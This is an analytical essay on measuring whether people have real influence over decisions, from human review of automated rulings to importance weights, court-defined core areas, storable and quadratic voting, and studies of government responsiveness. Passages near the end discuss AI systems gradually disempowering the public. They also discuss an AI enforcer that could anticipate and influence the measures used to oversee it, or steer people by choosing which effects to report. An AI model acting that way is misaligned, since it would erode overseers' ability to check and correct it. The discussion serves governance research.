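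Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in making it. Anyone judging whether there was such involvement must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The Act doesn't otherwise define "meaningful", but ministers can specify by regulation that certain arrangements do or don't qualify. The Act also permits more automated decision-making than the old rules did, provided that people can make representations, get human intervention and contest the result. Whether a review would change the outcome will therefore matter for more decisions.

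### Telling deference from accuracy

Counting overrides is one tempting way to find out. In 2014 Poland began sorting unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Software assigned the profile from a computer-based interview, and a clerk at the job center could change it. Clerks did so in less than 1 percent of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group that studied the system. Reported reasons included lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. Poland abolished the system in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal found fault with its legal basis. Spanish police have likewise accepted about 95 percent of the risk levels that a program called VioGén assigns to women who report domestic violence, *The New York Times* reported in 2024.

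These low override rates could mean that human review is a weak check on the software, or that the software is nearly always right. In Poland, the clerks' reasons support the first reading. The rate alone can't settle the question because it depends on both how often the software errs and how often reviewers notice. If reviewers change 0.6 percent of decisions and never change a correct one, the software might be wrong 0.6 percent of the time, with every error caught, or 30 percent of the time, with one error in fifty caught. The rate can also understate reviewers' influence. If clerks who dislike a profile quietly adjust the answers before the software calculates it, override figures won't include those changes.

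Planting known errors would distinguish between these possibilities. The enforcer adds cases with deliberately wrong recommendations to the reviewers' normal work, without telling them which ones, and withdraws any mistaken approval before it affects anyone. If reviewers correct 180 of 200 planted errors, they are catching roughly 90 percent, so an override rate of 0.6 percent suggests that the software errs in fewer than one case in a hundred. If they correct only 4, the same override rate is compatible with many uncorrected mistakes. Airport security already uses this method, with software that inserts images of guns and other threats into X-ray pictures of real bags to see whether screeners notice.

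Thomas Dratsch and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with 27 radiologists in 2023. The radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. They were free to disagree with the suggestions, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20 percent of the time and the most experienced about 45 percent.

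Reviewers don't always defer, though. A technical fault at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, caused a risk-scoring tool to show some wrong scores to the staff who decide which reports to investigate. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the tool when the score was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault. These workers had other information about each family, which may be why they did better. An enforcer should probably test each kind of review separately, because results from one office may not carry over to another.

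The planted errors must resemble the errors the software makes. Reviewers who spot an applicant with a birth date in 1850 may still miss a subtly biased score. The test also shows only whether reviewers notice errors, so the enforcer has to check that their corrections take effect. For both reasons, a raw override rate is at best one input to a wider measure. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) lists the override rate among several trends to watch.

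Some decisions have no agreed right answer, so the enforcer has no known errors to plant. Whether a particular unemployed man would gain more from training or from a subsidized job, for example, may be a matter of judgment. The enforcer could instead give two groups of reviewers copies of the same old files, with opposite recommendations attached at random. The recommendation could reasonably tip the balance in borderline files. But if reviewers mostly approve whichever recommendation they see, even in files where colleagues who saw no recommendation nearly all agree on the answer, the recommendation is deciding the outcome and the right to human review has no practical effect.

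## Weighting decisions by importance

A person who can get a parking fine overturned on appeal has real influence, but over very little. If an enforcer simply counted the decisions people could change, a government could pass by holding binding votes on thousands of small matters, such as the color of park benches, while keeping control of taxes, policing and war. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, speculates that AI could produce something similar, with the public focused on visible but minor issues while AI systems take over the consequential decisions.

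The obvious repair is to give each decision an importance weight, multiply it by the person's chance of changing the outcome, and add up the results:

influence = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here w₁ is the weight of the first decision and p₁ is the chance of changing it. Suppose one resident has a 0.1 chance of changing each of 100 decisions about benches, and each decision has a weight of 1. Her score is 100 × 0.1 × 1, or 10. Another resident has a 0.01 chance of changing one decision, about whether the town keeps its hospital. That decision has a weight of 2,000, so her score is 0.01 × 2,000, or 20. Without weights, the first resident would rank higher, because she can expect to change 10 decisions and the second only 0.01. Weighting reverses that ranking whenever the hospital decision has a weight above 1,000.

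The political scientist Robert Dahl gave an early objection to sums of this kind in *The Concept of Power*. He measured power over a single response as the difference between two probabilities. If the Senate would raise taxes with probability 0.4 after a televised appeal by the president and 0.1 without one, the president's power is 0.3. But Dahl denied that anyone could add such figures across different kinds of decision. He could get ten students to turn up for a Friday afternoon exam almost without fail, while the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the limit. He thought it arbitrary to say who had more power, because no valid method combines the kind of response, the number of people and the change in probability into one scale.

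An importance weight is an attempt to do that. Dahl's objection doesn't rule it out, but it does mean the weight is partly a judgment about how much an exam matters compared with a parking space. Who should make that judgment is a separate problem.

### What goes into a weight

A decision's importance depends at least on how many people it affects and how much it affects each of them. For example, Gelman and his co-authors put the average American voter's chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election at about 1 in 60 million. If the choice of president made a difference worth $100 to each of 300 million people, $30 billion was at stake, and the voter's weighted influence was $500. In a competitive election, the chance of being decisive is roughly one divided by the number of voters, so multiplying it by the number of people affected roughly cancels the effect of the electorate's size.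 This removes most of the strict test's bias against large democracies.

However, nearly all of that $500 comes from effects on other people. If the weight included only the voter's own gains or losses, her influence would be worth far less than a cent, and a vote on her own street would probably score higher than a vote for president. Weighting by total effect seems better for someone who values citizens' share in governing a country, and weighting by personal effect seems better for someone who values control over their own life.

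A weight should also reflect how long a decision lasts. Suppose a decision makes a difference of 1 unit a year and has a fixed chance, r, of surviving from each year to the next. Its expected total effect is 1/(1 − r), which is 2 units if r is 0.5 and 20 units if r is 0.95. If nobody can ever reverse the decision, r is 1 and the total is infinite, so a minor permanent change would outweigh any temporary one, however large. To avoid this, an enforcer would have to stop counting at some date or give distant years less weight.

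A decision that people may legally reverse can still be hard to reverse in practice. Americans elect the House of Representatives every two years, so they can soon vote to undo any result. *Long-Term Consequences of Election Results* (Fowler and Hall 2015) examines what happens after elections so close that the winner was more or less random. A narrowly elected Republican was 39.1 percentage points more likely to cast a conservative vote in the House than a narrowly elected Democrat would have been. A decade later, the party that had won the close race was still more likely than not to hold the seat. In the U.S. Senate and the lower houses of state legislatures, the effects on how the seat's holder voted lasted more than two decades. Fowler and Hall think the main reason is that individual politicians keep winning reelection.

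Consistent with that explanation, they found smaller long-term effects in state legislatures with term limits. But Olson, in *Legislative Term Limits and Ideological Representation*, found signs that term limits widen the gap between how Democrats and Republicans represent evenly matched districts. Term limits might therefore raise the stakes of an election while shortening its effects, so they could either increase or decrease its weight.

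### The gap between the options

A vote on a serious topic can have very little at stake. Suppose a council must choose between a hospital budget of $50 million and one of $50.1 million, so that a member with the deciding vote moves $100,000. If the alternative to $50 million were to close the hospital, the same member would move 500 times as much. A decision's weight should therefore depend on how much the possible outcomes differ, and its topic is only a rough guide to that. Riker's *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* describes a compatible view of influence, in which people who cannot narrow the range or value of possible outcomes have no control over the future.

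But a small gap does not always mean that voters lack influence. The gap may be small because someone with agenda control removed the serious alternatives, or because the candidates moved toward what voters want. In Anthony Downs's 1957 model of elections, two candidates who care only about winning both adopt the policy that the median voter prefers. It then makes no difference who wins, but both candidates would change their policy if voters changed their minds. An enforcer who looked only at the gap would give this election a weight of zero, even though voters could hardly have more influence over policy.

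*Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?* (Lee, Moretti and Butler, 2004) examined which kind of influence voters have over the U.S. House. Voters "affect" policies if candidates adjust their positions to win votes, and only "elect" policies if they choose between candidates whose positions are fixed.

One could tell the difference if a coin toss had decided who won a House seat in 1992. The winning party would have had an advantage in 1994, because voters tend to reelect sitting members. If voters affect policies, a party with an advantage can move away from the center, while a weaker party has to compromise. A Democrat elected in 1994 should then vote more liberally if the Democrats had won the toss in 1992. If voters only elect policies, the toss would change the chance that a Democrat held the seat after 1994, but not how a Democrat voted.

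In place of coin tosses, Lee and colleagues used 915 races between 1946 and 1995 in which the Democrat got between 48 and 52 percent of the vote. They measured members' voting by their scores from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal organization that picks about 20 votes in each two-year Congress and rates members from 0 to 100. Narrowly elected Democrats scored 47.6 points higher than narrowly elected Republicans. Winning a close race raised a party's chance of winning the seat at the next election by 0.48. If candidates' positions were fixed, a narrow Democratic win should therefore have raised the seat's score in the following Congress by 0.48 × 47.6, or about 22.8 points. The actual rise was 21.2 points, which left nothing to be explained by candidates adjusting their positions.

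An enforcer could use these figures to set a weight. In a close race, changing the winner moved the seat's score by 47.6 points in one Congress and 21.2 in the next, or 68.8 points over the two, not counting any later effects. The score depends on someone's view of importance, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of the 20 votes and their weights is arbitrary. They found the same pattern using a measure based on all recorded votes and ratings from other interest groups. That supports their conclusion about fixed positions, but it doesn't show how much the votes mattered in anyone's life.

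The decisions may not have mattered as much as the scores suggest. *Noisy Retrospection* (Dynes and Holbein, 2019) found that Democratic-run and Republican-run U.S. states perform equally well on measures such as the economy, education and crime. The podcast host Matt Grossmann describes this in *Do Democrats and Republicans get different results?* as a finding about near-term effects, so differences could still appear more slowly. A policy could also help some residents and hurt others without changing a state's averages.

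Marshall (2022), in *Can Close Election Regression Discontinuity Designs Identify Effects of Winning Politician Characteristics?*, raises a different problem, which is that comparisons of close winners include any other differences between the candidates that kept the race close. For example, a party that is unpopular in a district may come close to winning only with an unusually capable candidate. This is a serious problem for studying the effect of party alone, but it matters less for an importance weight, because voters choose between whole candidates.

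### Do voters also move the candidates?

Button (2018), in *A Replication of “Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?”*, repeated the 2004 study with newer statistical methods and elections up to 2012, and got the same results. Other researchers have questioned whether the method can detect voters' effect on positions. Albouy (2011), in *Do voters affect or elect policies?*, applied it to the Senate and also got a result near zero, even though senators moderate their positions as their next election approaches. He argues that junior members prefer to vote more extremely than senior ones, however safe their seats. When the party that lost the close race wins the next one, its new member is usually junior, so her more extreme votes could hide any compromise that her weak electoral position forced on her. His corrected estimates give more support to the view that competition moderates candidates.

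*Out of Office, Out of Step?* (Schönenberger 2024) studies the weeks between a November election and January, when defeated House members still vote but no longer have to please voters. It compares members who narrowly lost with members of the same party who narrowly won. The losers moved toward the extremes by 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, about 17 percent of the distance between a defeated member and the successor from the other party. The shift was larger among members whose seats had been less safe, as one would expect if fear of losing had been holding them back.

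In *How Do Voters Matter?*, Jones and Walsh (2016) studied House districts whose boundaries changed in the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. Districts that gained Democratic voters got more liberal representation. About 63 percent of the change came from a higher chance of electing a Democrat, and the rest from differences in how members of the same party voted. Some of that remainder may also depend on who gets elected, since a more Democratic district might choose a more liberal candidate within either party.

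Candidates also change what they say on their websites, though a website is easier to change than a voting record. In *Keep Your Enemies Closer*, Di Tella, Kotti and colleagues (2023) compared the websites of House candidates before and after their primaries and found that Democrats shifted toward the center by 0.33 standard deviations and Republicans by 0.42. Unlike French candidates, they did not move measurably toward their particular opponent's ideology.

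These studies suggest that voters influence the House mostly by choosing its members, and less by changing how those members act. A weight based on the gap between candidates would therefore capture most of what is at stake in an election, but an enforcer should add something for voters' influence on members' behavior. How much to add probably depends on the issue. Bouton, Conconi and colleagues (2019) found that as reelection approaches, Democratic senators become more likely to vote for gun rights and Republican senators more likely to vote for environmental protection, but senators' votes on reproductive rights don't shift. In their model, the shifts come from minorities who care intensely about one issue, and on reproductive rights there are such minorities on both sides. The influence may therefore belong to those minorities and not to voters in general.

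### Splitting, merging and delegating

Any count of decisions depends on where one decision ends and the next begins. Suppose the council divides the hospital question, which has a weight of 2,000, into 200 votes on separate wards, each with a weight of 10. If a resident still has a 0.01 chance of changing each result, the number of decisions she can expect to change rises from 0.01 to 2, although she has gained no real influence. Her weighted sum stays at 20. Splitting decisions cannot inflate the sum as long as the weights of the parts add up to the weight of the whole and her chances stay the same.

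But adding up the weights of separate votes can overstate or understate what is at stake. Suppose the hospital needs both a building and a staff, and the council approves each by one vote. A member of both majorities could have stopped the hospital by changing either vote. Each vote therefore seems to deserve the full weight of 2,000, which makes 4,000 in total for one hospital. The total is too low if the council instead funds two hospitals and the town would have been almost as well off with one. Changing either vote alone would do little harm, so both get a low weight, even though together they decide whether the town has a hospital at all. The enforcer can avoid both errors by listing the outcomes that matter and estimating how likely it is that the member could have changed each one through any combination of her votes.

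Merging decisions also reduces influence. If the council puts closing the hospital and cutting taxes into a single proposal, a resident who wants to keep the hospital and cut taxes cannot vote for both. Even if her vote is decisive, she can get one only by giving up the other. Whoever bundled the proposals has used agenda control to limit her influence over two important matters. The sum will overstate her influence if it counts her as having full influence over each.

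Delegation raises the risk of double counting. Suppose residents elect a town manager who will make ten decisions, each with a weight of 5, and the two candidates would decide six of them differently. The election has a weight of 30, so a resident with a 0.01 chance of deciding it has an influence of 0.3. An enforcer who also credited her with influence over the six later decisions, for helping to choose the manager, would count the same influence twice and get 0.6. But if she also has a separate 0.1 chance of changing one of the decisions on appeal, whoever the manager is, that adds 0.5 and brings her total to 0.8.

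Votes on the rules of the political system are harder to weight. Suppose residents vote on whether to replace their elected council with an appointed one that would, as far as anyone can tell, make the same decisions. If the weight includes only differences in outcomes, this vote gets no weight. Yet the residents would lose their ability to change those decisions if they later disagreed with them, and the counterfactual-influence criterion is meant to protect that ability. If the referendum's weight also included the value of all the influence they might lose, the double counting would return, since the enforcer already scores influence over each later decision. It might be simpler to treat the rules as a separate area in which people must always have some influence.

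### Sums and minimums

Whatever the weights, a sum allows a lot of influence in one area to make up for none in another. The table gives a typical resident's weighted influence in three towns. The minimum is 5 points in health care and 5 in policing.

| Town | Health care | Policing | Parks | Sum | Meets the minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | Yes |
| B | 30 | 0 | 20 | 50 | No |
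| C | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 | Yes |

Town B has the highest sum, but its residents can do nothing about a police force that may arrest them, and having more influence over parks does little to make up for that. Under the minimum, Town B fails and Town C passes, even though Town C has the lowest sum.

A minimum for each area also avoids part of Dahl's objection. The enforcer still has to compare decisions within policing, but it doesn't have to decide how many parks are worth one police force. However, points above the minimum don't count, so a town with 5 points in each vital area does as well as one with 500. An enforcer could therefore require the minimums first and use the sum only to compare towns that meet them. It could also multiply the scores in the vital areas, which gives Towns A and C 100 each and Town B zero. Multiplying avoids a sharp cutoff between 4.9 and 5 points, but a large score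 in one area can still make up for a very small one in another.

Like individual decisions, areas can be split or merged. If the enforcer combined health care and policing into an area called public services, Town B would pass easily with 30 points, even though its residents would still have no say over the police.

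## Who decides which decisions are important

Whoever sets the areas and the weights can keep people's rights formally meaningful while reserving the decisions that matter. Suppose a government must let residents control at least half of all decisions by weight. It gives them 100 decisions about benches, each with a weight of 1, and keeps the hospital decision, which has a weight of 2,000. The residents control 100 of 2,100 points, or about 5 percent. But if the government may set the weights, it can cut the hospital decision's weight to 80. The residents then control 100 of 180 points, or about 56 percent, so the government meets the requirement while controlling the same decisions as before.

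Having the residents vote on the weights instead leads to an infinite regress. That vote is also a political right, so the test applies to it too. It is meaningful only if different votes would produce different weights and the choice of weights is important. Someone has to judge that importance, and if the residents vote on that as well, the same problem arises for the new vote.

The regress does little harm in easy cases. Any sensible set of weights puts war above park benches, so an enforcer can fail a government that lets people influence only decisions about benches. It is much less obvious whether rent rules matter more than the school curriculum. Somebody has to settle such questions, and one can then ask whether people's choices would change that decision-maker's answer.

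### A court's list

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court came close to applying the counterfactual-influence criterion to a whole parliament in 1993, when it heard complaints against the Maastricht Treaty, which founded the European Union. According to the court's *Press Release No. 39/1993 of 12 October 1993*, Germans' constitutional right to vote for the Bundestag covers influence over public authority as well as access to a ballot, so Germany may not transfer so many powers to Europe that elections become "void of meaning". The Bundestag must keep powers of substantial importance. The court found that it still had them and let the treaty stand.

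After a later case, Dieter Grimm, a former judge of the court, explained the reasoning in *Defending sovereign statehood against transforming the Union into a state* (2009). He argued that people who elect a body without substantial power have lost their most fundamental democratic right, even if nobody interferes with the election.

That later case concerned the Treaty of Lisbon, which gave the EU further powers. In the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 30 June 2009* (2009), the judges named five areas that they considered crucial to democratic self-government:

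- **Criminal law**, because Europeans share only some of the moral views that determine which conduct deserves punishment.
- **The use of force**, by the police at home and the army abroad. The Bundestag must approve each foreign deployment, since deployments put people at risk and can entangle the country in a conflict.
- **Taxes and spending**, because the budget is where parliament weighs what citizens pay against what they receive.
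- **Social policy**, including the guarantee of a minimum standard of living.
- **Culture**, including schools, family law and relations with religious communities.

The court allowed some European involvement in these areas, such as joint military command centers, and denied that a state must keep any fixed set of powers. It approved the treaty but struck down part of an accompanying German law because it gave parliament too little say over later changes. In certain areas, the government now needed parliament to vote in favor before it could agree to replace unanimous decisions in Europe with majority decisions.

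Critics called the list arbitrary. Halberstam and Möllers, in *The German Constitutional Court says "Ja zu Deutschland!"* (2009), found no theory behind it and concluded that the court had taken the "leftovers of European integration" and declared them essential. The court claimed that these matters had always been crucial, but religion was a subject of international treaties when the modern idea of sovereignty arose. The list also omits private law and the currency. Bieber (2009), in *An Association of Sovereign States*, also noted that the currency was missing and that the list avoids any conflict with the powers the EU already had.

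Grimm thought the court's main reasoning was constitutionally sound. His view supports the link between the right to vote and parliament's powers, but it doesn't show that these five areas are the right ones. The best defense of the list is the court's reasons for each area, which concern how deeply a decision affects people and how much it depends on public debate. Those are sensible grounds for an importance weight. Applying them consistently would probably add the currency to the list, since interest rates affect jobs and mortgages. The critics therefore have a good case that the list is incomplete and suspiciously convenient, but a weaker case against the areas on it.

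Halberstam and Möllers also doubted that the extra votes would give parliament more influence. In a parliamentary system, the majority's main job is to support the government, so it will usually approve what the government has negotiated. Parliament would then share the blame for results it had not shaped. If they are right, the court protected parliament's formal power over important matters without protecting its influence.

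In 2024 the court dismissed a small party's challenge to a European rule that requires parties to win 2 percent of the vote to enter the European Parliament. Knecht (2025), in *Breaking with Lisbon*, argues that the reasoning departs from the 2009 judgment. The court now accepted that the European Parliament represents EU citizens as such, which it had previously denied. It also held that Germany's responsibility for European integration includes helping the EU's institutions to function, as well as keeping integration within limits. If citizens have real influence through the European Parliament, moving a decision to the EU dilutes their influence but doesn't remove it, which makes a list of reserved areas less necessary.

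Knecht doesn't claim that the court has dropped the list, and he stresses that its standards of review are unchanged. *How a Paradoxical Protection of Democracy Can Fade Away* (2026) goes further, arguing that German policy and the court itself have moved into areas that the 2009 Lisbon judgment tried to block. The court's 2022 approval of the EU's joint borrowing after the pandemic is probably an example, since the Lisbon judgment included borrowing among the essential areas.

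German voters have some influence over these judgments about importance, because the two houses of parliament elect the judges. Knecht links the new approach partly to new judges, and the last judge who had taken part in the Lisbon judgment left in 2020. But this influence is slow and indirect. Voters also can't overrule the court by amending the constitution, because the court relies on the principle of democracy, which no amendment may alter.

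### Spending votes where they matter

One could also infer which decisions are important from how people use limited influence. An ordinary ballot doesn't show how much a decision matters to each voter, because someone who barely cares has the same vote as someone whose livelihood is at stake. In 2005 the economist Alessandra Casella proposed storable votes, which people can save for the decisions that matter most to them.

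Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo face three decisions, one of which is whether to close a clinic. Ann badly wants to keep it, while Ben and Cleo would mildly prefer to close it. Under majority rule, she loses 2–1. With storable votes, each person has three votes to divide among the decisions, so Ann can put all three of hers on the clinic. If Ben and Cleo each cast one vote per decision, she wins 3–2 but has no votes left for the other two decisions. If Ben and Cleo had cared as much as she did, they could have put more votes on the clinic and beaten her.

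In 2006, Casella, Andrew Gelman and Thomas Palfrey reported laboratory tests of storable votes. Participants did not find the best strategy, which is hard to work out, but they generally cast more votes when they had more at stake, and that was enough to bring their total payoffs very close to the theoretical prediction. In a later study, Casella and colleagues asked Columbia University students where they would cast one extra vote in their student elections. In simulations based on the answers, a minority with particularly strong preferences won at least one contest 15 to 30 percent of the time.

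Quadratic voting, which the economist Glen Weyl has promoted, gives each person a budget of credits. The number of credits used on an issue is the square of the number of votes cast on it, so one vote takes 1 credit, two take 4 and three take 9. A resident with 25 credits could cast five votes on the clinic, or four on the clinic and three on the library, since 16 + 9 = 25. If every extra vote is equally likely to matter, she does best by casting votes in proportion to her stake in each issue. A split of four to three suggests that she cares roughly a third more about the clinic than the library. If each vote took one credit, she would do best to put all 25 on the clinic, and nobody would learn how much she cared about the library.

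Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used quadratic voting in 2019 to prioritize more than 100 bills that needed funding. In 2021 Ti-Chung Cheng and colleagues found that quadratic votes matched people's behavior, such as their donations, better than ratings on an ordinary survey scale, if people had enough voting credits. Alessandra Casella and Luis Sanchez tested quadratic voting and storable votes on two samples of Californians, using four initiatives prepared for the 2016 ballot. Both systems let minorities sometimes win and gave higher expected welfare than majority voting.

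An enforcer could give everyone equal credits to spend on decisions and weight each decision by the total spent on it. These weights would have the advantage of changing when people's priorities did. But in many laboratory experiments, researchers tell participants what each decision is worth to them, whereas citizens must find out for themselves. They might spend many credits on the design of a flag and none on a pension formula that will cost them thousands. Someone with two jobs also has less time than a lobbyist to learn which decisions affect her, so equal credits would still give her interests too little weight.

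Strategic voting would also distort the totals. Ann might save her votes because she fears a worse proposal next year, or because she expects to lose badly now whatever she does, so saving them doesn't show that she is indifferent to the current proposal.

People can also gain by trading votes. Suppose Ann cares only about the clinic and Ben only about the library, and each has 100 credits. Each can cast 10 votes on their own issue. If each instead spends 49 credits on each issue, together they cast 14 votes on the clinic and 14 on the library. Both are better off, but the enforcer would conclude that each of them cares equally about both issues.

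### Questions that never come up

People can use their votes only on questions that someone puts before them. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), Dahl made control of the agenda one of his criteria for democracy. The people must have the final say over which matters are important enough to decide themselves. They may delegate other decisions, as long as they can take them back.

Dahl had faced this problem when he studied who had power in New Haven in the 1950s. He looked at urban redevelopment, public schools and party nominations. In 1962 Bachrach and Baratz objected that he had no sound way of knowing that these were the important issues. Powerful people can also use their influence to confine politics to questions that don't threaten them. An enforcer who weights only the decisions that governments make will miss this kind of power, however good the weights are.

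East Chicago, Indiana, passed a law against air pollution in 1949, but neighboring Gary, which also had dirty air, waited until 1962. U.S. Steel dominated Gary's economy, and Matthew Crenson argued in 1971 that its reputation for power kept the issue off the agenda even though the company did very little. An enforcer could make a similar comparison, looking for questions that similar towns have decided and this one has not. However, this method can't find a question that every town has avoided, and people may not have raised an issue simply because they are content.

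AI systems could narrow the agenda without anyone intending it. Sahoo imagines systems that select and amplify whatever holds people's attention. Officials may know that preventing an economic collapse would do far more good than handling the latest visible crisis, but still move money and staff to the crisis. The analysts who could have foreseen the collapse leave or go to work on emergencies, and eventually nobody is left to raise the issue.

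In Sahoo's simulations, people's capacity to contest decisions falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years. Procedures for contesting decisions and guaranteed attention for high-impact issues delay this to 25 to 35 years. The dates depend on the model's assumptions, so they are not forecasts for any real government. But the mechanism is plausible, and it would also undermine weights based on votes, because people would use their votes on the issues the systems had made prominent.

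### An AI system as judge

A capable AI enforcer might do better by estimating how each decision will affect people's lives. It could recognize that the pension formula matters more than the flag. But whoever sets the weight of each decision also decides which powers people must have. If AI systems run much of the government, an AI enforcer will be deciding whether people must have powers that it or similar systems would otherwise hold.

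In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) describes a second regress that arises when an AI system is far more capable than the people overseeing it. To know whether it governs well, they need an independent measure of its performance. To know whether that measure captures what they value, they may need abilities that only the AI system has. The system may also be able to anticipate and influence the measure. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund's point that knowing more than others doesn't by itself give anyone the right to rule them.

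This argument is strongest for predictions that nobody else can check and weaker for the value judgments that go into a weight. An AI system could predict that a new pension formula will cost 2 million people 5 percent of their income, and people could then decide whether that is worse than longer waits for surgery. People would still judge importance, but the system could steer them by choosing which effects to report. Predictions from several independent systems would make such steering harder. Rost analyzes a single system but acknowledges that several with different objectives might check one another.

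### Lists, call-ins and panels

A fixed list of core areas prevents the government from setting the weights of a few vital decisions. Sahoo proposes constitutionally protected budgets for preventing long-term problems, which only a supermajority could change, and a class of high-impact decisions that always require human deliberation. A short list is easy to monitor and hard to erode gradually. But someone must still decide which new decisions fall under it, and the list may become outdated. The U.S. Supreme Court ran into the first problem when it tried to protect the traditional functions of state governments from federal regulation. It began in 1976 and gave up in 1985, after finding the category unworkable.

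If people have a right to call in decisions for review, nobody has to define in advance which ones are important. In Switzerland, 50,000 citizens can force a national vote on a new federal law, for any reason, by signing a petition within 100 days. However, well-organized groups find it easier to collect signatures, and people can't call in a decision they haven't heard about. If AI systems made thousands of decisions a day, even a generous deadline would be little help unless someone drew attention to the ones that mattered.

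The right must also have consequences. Rost discusses the EU's "yellow card", which lets national parliaments object that a proposed European law deals with something better left to member states. If the objections reach a third of the parliaments' allotted votes, the European Commission must review the proposal but may keep it. In 2012, twelve parliaments objected to a proposal on the right to strike and other collective action. The Commission withdrew the proposal, but said the reason was a lack of support among national governments. If so, the objections may have made no difference.

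A randomly chosen panel could also review the weights. For AI development, *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends that a democratic process, such as a deliberative council advised by experts, decide how much weight each group's preferences get, so that developers can't use technical arguments to override the public. The German-speaking community of Belgium has had a permanent citizens' council since 2019. Its 24 members, drawn by lot from people who have served on citizens' assemblies, choose the topics for new assemblies. The regional parliament must respond to an assembly's recommendations but doesn't have to follow them.

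Most people would never sit on such a panel, but it can still pass the group-level test. Suppose 60 percent of the population thinks policing belongs among the vital areas. If 101 randomly chosen people vote according to the opinions they already hold, a majority will vote to include it about 98 percent of the time. If public support drops to 40 percent, that figure falls to about 2 percent. Unlike most voters, panel members would also have time to study the question. The main danger is that whoever picks the experts and writes the briefing papers could influence the result.

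The three methods work better together, because a call-in right and a panel can bring up matters that a fixed list omits. It should also be easier to add an area to the list than to remove one. Wrongly adding a minor matter such as park benches wastes some time, but a government that can remove policing can escape the test. A panel could therefore add areas on its own, while removing one would also require a referendum. Someone would still have to write these rules, so the regress remains, but no government could drop an area without its citizens' consent.

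## What studies of government responsiveness have measured

The largest attempt to measure popular influence over many decisions comes from political science. Researchers in the field ask whether governments are more likely to adopt a policy when more people want it, and rarely ask whether anyone was decisive. Their test applies to groups and varies people's preferences instead of their ballots.

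Martin Gilens, a political scientist, built the best-known data set of this kind. His team collected questions from national opinion surveys between 1981 and 2002 that asked Americans whether they favored a particular change in policy. For each question, he estimated support among people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income, and the team then checked whether the change happened within four years. His main analyses use 1,779 questions. A regression estimates how the chance of adoption rises with support:

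adoption = α + β × support + error

Here α is a baseline, and β measures responsiveness. If β is zero, popular changes are no more likely to happen than unpopular ones. To compare groups, researchers give each group its own support term, so each β estimates the effect of one group's support with the other groups' support held fixed.

In 2014 Gilens and Benjamin Page compared average citizens, affluent citizens and organized interest groups in this way. Bashir (2015) reprints their estimates of β:

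| | Each group alone | All three together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens (50th percentile) | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens (90th percentile) | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Average citizens seem influential when considered alone, but their estimated influence almost disappears when the regression also includes affluent people and interest groups. In the combined model, a policy change had about an 18 percent chance of adoption when one in five affluent people favored it, and about a 45 percent chance when four in five did. For average citizens, the figure stayed near 30 percent regardless of their level of support. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence". Newspapers reported that the United States was an oligarchy, though Gilens and Page had not said so.

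If the model's estimates are right, middle-income Americans could have changed their minds about hundreds of policies without changing what their government did. But the model explains only about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes, so it leaves out most of what decides whether a policy passes.

### Winning without influence

In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien used Gilens's data and found that majorities of affluent and middle-income Americans took the same side on about nine policy questions in ten. They took opposite sides on 185 questions. According to Reason's *No, the U.S. Is Not an Oligarchy*, the outcome matched the middle-income majority's preference on 87 of these, or 47 percent, and the affluent majority's on the other 53 percent.

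A government that decided each of the 185 questions by coin toss would have produced about the same near-equal win rates. Bartels (2023), in *Measuring Political Inequality*, therefore separates congruence from influence, as Kolodny does. Win rates measure only congruence, which is how often people get what they want.

People who oppose a policy change win whenever the policy stays the same, which happened about two thirds of the time in Gilens's data. Bashir found that when the two groups disagreed, the middle-income group was more likely to favor the status quo. Some of its 87 wins may therefore be due more to the slowness of Congress than to anything middle-income people did.

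Bartels has two further objections to relying on the 185 disagreements. First, the sample is small. By the usual formula for sampling error, the affluent group's underlying win rate could be anywhere from about 46 to 60 percent, so the result is consistent with equality but doesn't establish it. Second, the other 1,594 questions are still informative, because support varies even when majorities agree. A change that 90 percent of the affluent and 55 percent of the middle favor may be more likely to be adopted than one with those figures reversed. On those 1,594 questions alone, the estimates were 0.76 for the affluent and 0.03 for the middle, the same as in the full data.

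Gilens and Page use the phrase "democracy by coincidence" for a system in which ordinary citizens get what they want only because they happen to agree with the people who have influence. The mayor who carries out only the council votes she already agrees with is a small example. In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, Peter Enns tried to measure the extent of such coincidence. He reported that support among the two income groups differed by 10 percentage points or less on 82 percent of the questions. On the rest, the policies that one group liked most were still usually the ones the other liked most, with a correlation of 0.68.

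Enns then imagined a government that ignored the affluent and responded to the middle exactly as strongly as Gilens thought the real one responded to the affluent. For about two thirds of the questions on which the two groups differed by more than 10 points, the predicted chance of adoption stayed within the margin of error of the original prediction. Making the same switch between strong Democrats and strong Republicans changed the predictions much more, and only about a quarter stayed within the margin of error.

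In *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* (2015), Gilens quoted his earlier description of ordinary citizens as "more or less coincident beneficiaries rather than causes" of their victories. He also noted that the affluent were twice as likely as middle-income citizens to see the policies they strongly favored adopted. Enns replied in *Reconsidering the Middle* (2015) that this comparison used only 5.1 percent of the data. Giving middle-income citizens the same success rate on those policies would have changed about 20 outcomes, or 1.1 percent of the total.

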